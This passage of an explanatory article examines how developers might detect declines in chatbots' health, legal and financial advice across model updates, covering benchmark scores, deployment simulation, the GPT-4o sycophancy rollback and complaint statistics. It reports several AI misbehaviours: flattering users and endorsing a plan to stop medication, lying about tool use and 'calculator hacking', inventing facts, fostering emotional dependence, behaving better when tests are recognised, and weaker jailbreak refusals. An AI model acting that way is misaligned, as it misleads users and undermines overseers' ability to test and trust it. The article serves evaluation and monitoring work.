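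The statistic measures the share of answers that changed between safe and harmful, but not the direction of the change. Suppose one update to a model turns 30 safe answers in 1,000 harmful and 30 harmful answers safe, while a different update turns 60 safe answers harmful and improves none. The statistic is 6% for both updates, so a developer needs to report the two counts, b and c, separately.

Even an unchanged model will get somewhat different results when it is tested twice. If it gives a harmful answer to a question 10% of the time, exactly one of two answers to that question will be harmful 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A null test, which compares the model with itself, shows how much change to expect by chance.

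The statistic also depends on what the judge records. If the judge records only whether an answer recommends medical care, "call an ambulance now" and "see a doctor this week" are recorded the same way. A model could move from the first answer to the second, and the statistic would not show the drift.

### Law and money have thinner suites

No test as extensive as HealthBench covers the public's everyday questions about law and personal finance. The nearest public suite is probably *PRBench* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, which has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 grading criteria across the two fields. But lawyers and finance professionals drew the tasks from their own work, so it is more like HealthBench Professional than a test of everyday questions, such as a tenant asking about a summons.

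OpenAI tests its models on a "High Stakes" set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A judge with web access measures the share of claims that are factually wrong and the share of answers with at least one factual error. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two August models, had an error rate more than 60% below that of GPT-5.5 Instant.

OpenAI's test is a useful test of knowledge, but it would miss many failures of care. If a customer with a £3,000 card debt asks a lender's chatbot about a holiday loan, a reply that describes the loan accurately but never mentions the debt contains no factual error. OpenAI also gives one result for health, legal and financial advice combined, so better medical answers could hide worse legal ones.

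### Health scores from one version to the next

OpenAI publishes HealthBench scores in its system cards. The table below gives scores out of 100 for some recent models. HealthBench Hard contains the more difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on.

| Model | System card | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
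| GPT-5.3 Instant | August | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | August | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | September | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

The cards list two HealthBench Professional scores for GPT-5.6 Sol that are 6.5 points apart. OpenAI was serving two versions under that name, one from July and one from August, and the reasoning settings may also have differed. The cards don't include enough information to tell which explanation is right. The gap is larger than the 4.2 points by which GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor.

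Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds 2.99 for every 500 below. GPT-5.6 Sol's August score was 3.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant's, but 2.4 of those points came from the adjustment.

Mistakes in running the tests can change a score as well. On September 22, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health results because it had configured the evaluations wrongly. The software company Vellum had earlier listed the model's HealthBench Professional score as 63.4, 1.3 points below the corrected figure. In Vellum's comparison, the score also fell from 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 to 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. Readers can't tell from a single average whether Fable 5.1 knew less medicine, wrote in a style that earned fewer points, or took less care.

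HealthBench Consensus is probably the closest of the four to a test of values, since many of its criteria concern behaviours such as sending people to hospital and admitting uncertainty. Its scores stayed between 94.6 and 95.6 while scores on HealthBench Professional nearly doubled. This is mildly reassuring, but one behaviour could have got worse while another improved, and the cards don't give results for each criterion.

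OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a dedicated mental health test suite, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, but this one includes everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, lists it alongside HealthBench. The wider range is useful because models that handle emergencies well can still fail in other conversations. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants and found that newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes struggled with requests for stories or roleplay about suicide.

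### Which reasoning setting to test

For the August update, OpenAI ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most people use the model that way. It tested dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, at the highest settings.

Kaplan's results support testing safety at low reasoning effort, because reasoning hid most of the harmful advice. The *SIGMA* study found the opposite, so low effort may not always reveal more. OpenAI reported several alignment tests at maximum effort in the September card. Ideally, a test suite for advice would cover both low and maximum effort.

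### Does a bad result stop a release?

Neither card's health section gives a score below which OpenAI would hold a model back. The company has firmer rules for other risks. Its Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds in biology and cybersecurity that require extra safeguards. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use.

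OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the August update despite its lower score on the self-harm test, because online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The self-harm test's simulated conversations were deliberately adversarial, so real users may well have been unaffected.

The card doesn't give the size of the experiments, so it's hard to judge how reassuring their results are. About 5 in every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies in ordinary ChatGPT traffic were bad responses about self-harm. By the formula for comparing two rates, a test would need about 470,000 replies from each version to detect a doubling of that rate, so a smaller experiment could easily have missed one.

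Abbas and colleagues suggest a stricter approach. A developer could put a price on some failures, such as a refund issued in error, and weigh them against the benefits of a better model. Severe failures, such as a dangerous clinical error, would have a fixed limit that no improvement elsewhere could offset. Under this rule, a developer running a regression suite would hold back a candidate that exceeded any one limit, however high its average score.

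If such a rule set the failure limit at 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 independent answers without a failure to be 95% confident that the model met it, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%.

Pre-release tests sometimes lead to changes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a check by outside specialists in biological risk, who received access on October 26. Four days later, they reported that an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop misuse of biology. OpenAI supplied updated versions for testing on November 6, and the corrected variant refused every such request. OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17.

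SecureBio found the problem only because it could test a variant without the surrounding filters. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout, so a test of the finished product would have missed the change in the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another regression in the same release. OpenAI found the new models less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and adjusted what the models would refuse.

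These examples concern dangerous requests, where a refusal is easy to recognise. A decline in the quality of advice is harder to spot, and a fixed set of tests can detect it only if the set includes the right questions. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, for example, had passed its tests before release.

### Replaying real conversations

*Deployment simulation* avoids the need to think up questions by replaying real past conversations with a candidate model and grading its new replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described OpenAI's version in June 2026. It has five steps:

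1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards everything after it.
2. The candidate writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A judge with fixed instructions labels each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
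5. After release, the same judge labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

If a man described his chest pain to the current version of a model last month, the candidate version would read the same conversation and write its own advice. He would never see that advice, so it would do no harm if it were bad.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying information. The conversations were with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. The judge looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and unsafe help with self-harm. The others mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing facts or lying about using tools.

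For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, just before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the model was in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, with some corrections to the comparison figures. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

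### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that simulating deployment was best at predicting the direction of a large change. Its predictions were right for 12 of the 13 types of disallowed content whose real rate rose or fell by at least half. For its launch decisions, OpenAI was using challenging prompts, a set of real messages that had caused trouble before. Tests with these prompts were right for 7 of the 13.

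Deployment simulation's advantage over challenging prompts is smaller than it looks, because three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, in which neither version had produced any extremist content in the test. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the change was small, deployment simulation was right in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

Predicting the exact rate was harder. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 10. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. They were closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but did worse on the average score the team had chosen in advance. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the forecasts were closer in 8.

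The table shows the categories most relevant to advice and two that involve tool use. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
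| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly anticipated a threefold rise in lying about tools. In the first five categories, however, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the forecasts. Encouragement of emotional dependence rose two and a half times, while the forecast was slightly below the old rate. An early warning should catch this sort of decline in care.

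The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. An audit of simulated replies would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, so the method can find a new problem and still give a wrong estimate of how common it will be.

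Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and the real product. They checked this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where a perfect simulation would have matched the real rate. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team has since fixed what it believes was the main cause, a difference in how it generated the simulated replies.

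Testers looking for value drift need to know whether the candidate behaves worse than the current version, which doesn't require an exact forecast. They can give both versions the same conversations in the same simulated conditions, so that flaws in the simulation that affect both equally cancel out. The direction results come from comparisons of this kind, so they are more relevant here than the errors in predicted rates.

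Using the same conversations also removes a source of confusion in real traffic. The researchers found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week during a single model's lifetime than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this, and so may changes in what people ask.

### Does the model treat the simulation as a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. This recognition, known as *evaluation awareness*, seems to be much rarer in replayed conversations than in conventional tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify each as a test or as real use. It labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional tests of coding, mathematics and alignment.

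They also checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it was considering how someone might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.08% of simulated replies and 0.12% of real ones, compared with 62% in a set of tests for scheming. As Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so realistic tests are becoming more valuable.

Simulations are harder to keep realistic when the model being tested uses tools. A model that books appointments or edits files needs responses to its actions, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI has another model invent the tools' responses, using the original conversation, saved files and past examples. In a trial with coding agents, a judge compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. With all this information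 available to the simulating model, the judge wrongly picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without it, the figure was 11.6%. The same approach will matter for health advice as chatbots gain access to medical records.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat's public chats from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared how often 19 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new replies and in real ChatGPT traffic.

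The estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is better than one might expect from such old conversations. But a margin wide enough to include 95% of them would be a factor of 11 in either direction. WildChat is therefore useful for telling a common problem from a rare one, but poor for estimating how common a problem is.

Comparing two versions of a model could still work if the errors affected both. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, comparisons using WildChat correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would behave better. That is better than chance, but too unreliable for an early warning.

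Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents. But the six include making up facts and concealing uncertainty, which matter just as much when someone asks about a lump or a tax bill. Outsiders also have more trouble judging concealed uncertainty because they usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the judge, the error for that category roughly tripled.

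Both sets of replies in this study also came through OpenAI's full safety system, which outsiders using the developer interface may not get.

### Adding medical, legal and financial advice

The published categories include self-harm, delusions, emotional dependence and concealed uncertainty, but none covers the quality of medical, legal or financial advice. If a new version told the man with chest pain to take an antacid, the judge would have no category for the mistake unless the reply also presented a guess as certain.

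The method could be used to test advice, since OpenAI describes it as a general technique for estimating any property of a model in use. If about 10% of conversations concern health, as in the Rutgers data, a random sample of 200,000 would include about 20,000 of them. If 1% of the answers were normally harmful, comparing two versions on that many conversations could detect a rise as small as about 0.3 percentage points. For the roughly 4% of conversations about people's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, the smallest detectable rise would be between 0.4 and 0.5 points. Both are well within the one-point target for a canary set.

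The sample may contain too few conversations about a specific emergency to detect a change in the advice. If one health conversation in ten thousand mentioned chest pain, the sample would contain two. Detecting a fall from 96% to 90% in the share of answers advising urgent care takes about 280 such conversations. The developer would have to search its records for more of them and test them separately. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for other rare failures, with a correction afterwards so that the extra cases do not distort the overall rate.

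Grading would take the most work. Physicians can't write ten criteria for each of 20,000 conversations, so the judge would need general questions, such as whether the reply tells the user to seek care as soon as the symptoms require, makes clear what the model can't know, and asks for any missing fact that would change the advice. OpenAI already has physicians look for missed warning signs, failure to ask for context and advice that ignores local healthcare. Lawyers and financial advisers would have to write their own questions, including whether a reply favours the company providing the chatbot over the user.

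Before relying on the judge, the developer should test it on answers with known faults, as Kaplan did, and run a null test on the old version. Whenever the new version gave worse advice, asking it a factual question on the same point would help rule out lost knowledge as the cause.

In a replayed conversation, the candidate inherits whatever the old version has already said, a weakness that matters particularly for advice. Suppose the old version asked the man whether his pain had spread, and he said it had reached his arm. A candidate that no longer asks such questions would still see his answer and correctly tell him to call an ambulance. The first message of each conversation avoids this problem, so the developer should report those results separately. To see whether the candidate asks good questions and uses the answers, the developer would also need a simulated patient who can reply.

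Some of the most consequential requests would still be missing. OpenAI's sample left out conversations with file attachments, such as a blood test, a tenancy agreement or a pension statement. It also left out temporary chats and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose those settings for private questions about their health, debts or legal troubles.

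## What do live monitoring and user reports add after release?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had started to flatter its users. This is probably the clearest real case of value drift in a commercial model. OpenAI had not intended the change, since its written rules discouraged sycophancy, but its usual tests before release had not stopped it.

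### How the GPT-4o update got through

The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier chats and recent data. One change added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Lambert (2025) adds in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that reinforcement learning with several rewards will optimize the simplest one.

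In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report from interviews with employees that OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to separate groups of users and compare the results. Users preferred the replies of a candidate that employees called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

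The offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good too. OpenAI's safety checks at the time included high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy.

Only the people who tried the model by hand had doubts. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and decided to release the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Lambert finds the mistake understandable, because researchers habitually trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

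The release was complete by Friday, April 25. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The original system prompt may have been part of the problem. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer who wrote that it had "unintended behavior effects".

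The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. Users had already given some warning of the wider problem in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

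OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight than short-term feedback. These promises still leave room for judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the model's worse self-harm result, though its online experiments for that release had counted bad responses rather than users' approval.

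### What canary questions might have shown

The public evidence is mostly replies that users chose to post, so we can only infer whether a canary set of health and money questions would have caught the update. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reported that when one Reddit user told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication, the reply began "I am so proud of you". Another user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

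In both cases the user seemed to want approval, so these were conflict questions. The update would probably have made little difference to plain factual questions, such as what can happen when someone suddenly stops an antidepressant. A canary set that paired the two kinds of question would therefore have had a good chance of showing the change and ruling out lost knowledge as its cause. About 30 independent answers from each version would have been enough to detect a rise from 10% to 40% in the share of conflict answers that endorsed a harmful plan, while a rise from 10% to 20% would have required about 200. These rates are invented, and the true rise may have been smaller, since people tend to post the most absurd replies.

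Using the March version as the reference would have understated the problem, because that version already flattered people. OpenAI found that memory of earlier chats sometimes made sycophancy worse, and a test in a fresh account would miss this effect. Lambert points out that testing it properly would require invented users with their own histories, and no set of them could cover everyone.

The update was in use for four or five days, so an outsider who ran a canary set once a month would have had only about a 15% chance of testing it. OpenAI could have run the same questions before release.

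### Monitoring health replies in real conversations

Live monitoring runs continuously and doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right question. OpenAI uses automated monitors, designed to protect users' privacy, to look for possible factual problems in ChatGPT's health replies. In June 2026, the company reported a 71% fall in replies with at least one flagged problem, based on a comparison of recent traffic that amounted to billions of health messages a week.

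Live monitoring collects so much data that chance is hardly a concern. If a monitor flags 1% of replies, comparing a million replies from each of two versions of a model would reveal a change as small as 0.04 percentage points. Almost any update would then produce a statistically significant difference, so the hard part is explaining what caused it.

The 71% fall is relative, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, and the first would spare users far more errors. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May, during the two months, so better medical knowledge is a likely cause. A change in what people ask could also lower the rate, as could shorter replies, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

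None of this is strong evidence about the model's values, because a reply can be free of factual errors and still fail the user. "I am so proud of you" contains no medical claim for a factuality monitor to flag. The reported fall is good evidence that ChatGPT's health replies became more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model became more or less flattering, or stayed the same.

OpenAI's physician reviews in the same announcement are more informative about care for the user. A panel of physicians compared replies from several models with answers written by other physicians, across 3,500 responses. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely to miss warning signs or fail to ask for context than older models or the physicians who wrote answers. A live monitor could count the same failures. It could also check whether a reply corrects a false belief the user clearly wants to keep,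 or mentions the drawbacks of a purchase the user is excited about.

A developer can separate a new model's effect from changes in what people ask by leaving a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a few weeks and having the same judge grade the replies both groups receive. OpenAI's A/B tests in April 2025 already divided users between the old and new models, and they might have exposed the flattery before the full release if OpenAI had graded the quality of the advice as well as users' reactions to it.

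Real conversations also continue after the advice, whereas deployment simulation stops at the model's next reply. A user may come back to say that the hospital diagnosed a heart attack, or that the landlord won a judgment. Such messages are probably rare, but they are among the few ways a developer can learn what the advice led to.

Live monitoring detects only the problems someone has decided to look for. In spring 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. After August, the company analysed a sample of conversations for such signs and found possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

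### Can users tell when advice is bad?

User reports help only if some users notice bad advice and connect it with the chatbot. The harm often appears too late for that. A tenant who ignores a summons on a chatbot's advice may not learn of the mistake for weeks, and a saver who picks the wrong pension may not learn of it for decades. Someone who follows advice to stay at home during a heart attack may die before they can report it.

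Many people also can't recognise bad advice when they read it. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about five common health problems. Five of the replies contained advice the researchers considered wrong, though no clinician had checked their labels. Between 42% and 77% of readers judged each of these five replies inaccurate. For chest pain, one of the two hardest cases, 42% rejected the wrong advice, 27% accepted it and the rest were neutral. These readers had been asked to judge accuracy, so ordinary users are probably less alert to errors.

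Averaged over the scenarios, readers rejected 58% of the wrong replies but also 14% of the right ones. Suppose ordinary users reacted the same way to a chatbot that gave wrong advice in 10 of every 1,000 replies. They would reject about 6 of the wrong replies and 134 of the right ones, 140 in all. If an update doubled the number of wrong replies to 20, the total would rise only to about 145, and a developer who counted unhappy users would barely notice the change.

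Other experiments also found that people trust wrong answers from a chatbot. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had participants rate medical answers without knowing who wrote them. Participants judged valid 95% of the accurate AI answers, 87% of the AI answers that physicians had rated as less accurate, and 81% of the answers written by doctors. The AI answers came from GPT-3, a very old model, but newer models write more fluently, so their mistakes may be no easier to spot.

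The chat format may make false health claims harder to spot. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) describes a Polish-language experiment that presented 405 people with the same four health claims as an article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two claims were false, including one that most people with high blood pressure need no medication. On a five-point credibility scale, readers of the article rated the true claims 0.99 points above the false ones. For readers of the ChatGPT version, the gap was 0.53, because the false claims seemed more believable. The gap was even smaller for the forum post, so the problem isn't unique to AI. People who used chatbots often were no more sceptical of the false claims than people who rarely did.

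People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they need to find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. The questions were not medical, but people who ask about a symptom or a contract seldom get quick feedback.

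*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with more detailed explanations of the risks of using AI for health information. The explanations lowered people's trust in the technology but did not make them more confident about when to rely on it. Such warnings might well lead users to complain more without making their complaints more accurate.

### Why ratings can rise as advice gets worse

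Ratings are also a weak signal because people like agreement. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic replies raised quality ratings by about 0.6 points and people's stated likelihood of returning by about 0.8. A monitor that tracked thumbs-up ratings would have recorded an improvement, even though the replies also made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship in question.

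Financial advice shows a similar pattern. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that participants trusted an extroverted AI adviser more than a conscientious one, even though the extroverted one gave worse advice. They also couldn't tell whether an adviser took their preferences into account, although they made better decisions when it did.

Users may not notice sycophancy even when they have used a less sycophantic chatbot for comparison. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 students two chatbots to help them fix machine-learning programs. One went along with the students' mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference in sycophancy. The study was small and covered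 only programming, so the 71% figure may not apply to health, legal or financial advice.

Users nevertheless noticed the GPT-4o update within a weekend. The flattery was extravagant, appeared on every kind of subject and took no expertise to recognise, unlike a wrong dose or a missed deadline. The complaints also came from people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as OpenAI's most vocal users, some of whom were deliberately testing the model with ridiculous ideas, whereas the A/B test had measured what ordinary users liked. A company that averages all its feedback could lose the few reports that matter most, so the pipeline should treat written complaints separately from ratings. It should also keep a set of ratings out of training, because a score that the model has learned to raise is no longer an independent check.

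### Counting complaints as drug regulators do

Drug regulators have long had to look for signs of harm in incomplete reports. Doctors and patients tell them about side effects, but regulators often don't know how many people took the drug or how many had the side effect without reporting it. One of their standard tools is the *reporting odds ratio*, which compares the mix of reports rather than the number. For a chatbot, it can show whether harm makes up a larger share of complaints after an update than before.

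Suppose a company received 2,000 reports about its chatbot's advice in the month before an update, and 40 of them described harm. In the month after, it received 3,000 reports, and 90 of them described harm.

| | Harm reports | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| After the update | 90 | 2,910 | 3,000 |

The odds that a report describes harm are the number of harm reports divided by the number of other reports. The ratio of the odds after the update to the odds before it is

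(90 / 2,910) / (40 / 1,960) = 0.0309 / 0.0204 = 1.52.

To find the uncertainty, we take the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is 0.416. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts:

√(1/90 + 1/2,910 + 1/40 + 1/1,960) = 0.192.

The 95% interval for the logarithm is 0.416 ± 1.96 × 0.192, or 0.039 to 0.793. Converting back gives an interval of 1.04 to 2.21 for the ratio. This narrowly excludes 1, the value that would mean no change, so the company has a signal worth investigating.

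The calculation assumes that reports are independent, so if 20 people send in the same screenshot, the company should count it once. Each report should also record the date of the conversation and the version that replied. Otherwise, the company could blame a new version for delayed harm from an old one.

### Under-reporting and publicity

Most people who suffer harm never report it, but this alone does not distort the ratio. If one harmed user in a hundred reports it both before and after the update, the missing reports cancel out. In general,

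measured ratio = true ratio × (change in harmed users' willingness to report) / (change in other users' willingness to report).

Under-reporting does make the result less precise. If half as many users had reported, leaving 20 harm reports among 1,000 and 45 among 1,500, the ratio would still be 1.52, but the interval would be 0.89 to 2.58 and there would be no signal. With ten times the original number of reports, the interval would narrow to 1.35 to 1.71.

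Publicity is more dangerous because it changes who reports. If the update had made no difference, we would expect about 60 harm reports among the 3,000. But if a newspaper story about a chatbot's bad medical advice made harmed users 50% more likely to report, there would be 90. The company would then see almost the same ratio without any change in the model. It can check for this by seeing whether the increase began with the update or with the story, and whether reports about conversations from before the update also rose.

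A burst of other complaints can hide real harm. Suppose the update in the example had also irritated people with its flattery, producing 3,000 more reports about tone. The same 90 harm reports would be among 6,000, and the ratio would fall to 0.75, as if the advice had become safer. A company could easily make this mistake after an update like GPT-4o's. But the company knows how many conversations took place, a kind of total that drug regulators often lack, so it can count harm reports per million health conversations. Complaints about tone don't affect that rate.

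A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the conversations behind the reports, but it doesn't prove that the model's values have changed. Some complaints are caused by other parts of the product, and others may come from organised campaigns. Harm can also follow from good advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, models working alone correctly identified the conditions in 94.9% of test cases, but people who consulted the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used other sources. A patient who left out a symptom or misread the reply could, in good faith, report the chatbot for a mistake unrelated to its values.

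### Doctors and lawyers as reporters

Doctors and lawyers may see people who acted on a chatbot's bad advice, such as a patient told to take an antacid when he needed emergency care, or a tenant who missed a legal deadline. They can recognise the error, judge whether it made the outcome worse and describe it precisely. A few dozen of their reports could be more useful than thousands of ratings, especially if they include the conversation.

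However, these professionals see a skewed sample. People who get good advice from a chatbot often don't need a doctor or lawyer, and most people with small losses don't consult one. Experts may also judge AI more harshly than they judge each other. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who didn't know the source of medical answers rated those from AI and those from doctors about equally. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy and completeness. The two groups were small and contained different people, so differences between the individual physicians may explain part of the gap.

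An expert's consistent bias largely cancels when comparing versions, as a judge model's does. To reduce sampling bias, a company can pay experts to grade a random selection of real replies every month, without telling them which version wrote each one. Voluntary reports would then be useful mainly for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to grade.

### What the law requires companies to report

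European law has an official reporting route, but it covers only serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. The definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. "Indirectly" matters for advice because a chatbot can harm a patient only through what somebody then does.

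Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and legislators have postponed the rules for those systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A general chatbot that answers health questions does not obviously belong to either group.

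The Act's provisions for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, are more relevant. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives reporting deadlines of 10 days for a death, or a reasonable suspicion that the model caused one, and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. Serious harm to property also counts, which might cover some disastrous financial advice. The EU also has a code of practice to help the makers of general-purpose models meet their obligations. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the code is voluntary and creates no new duties.

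These duties could bring individual disasters to an authority's attention, but they are poorly suited to detecting drift. The GPT-4o episode lasted less than a week, well under the time a company has to report a death. A company can also report only the harm it hears about, so the under-reporting described above also affects the official figures.

Serious incidents are also too few to show a change quickly. Suppose a company normally reports four a month and an authority investigates whenever the number reaches nine, which would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If an update doubled the true rate to eight a month, the authority would have only a 41% chance of noticing in the first month. A slight decline in everyday advice that affected millions of people without killing or seriously injuring any of them would never appear in these reports.

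## How often would the alarm be false?

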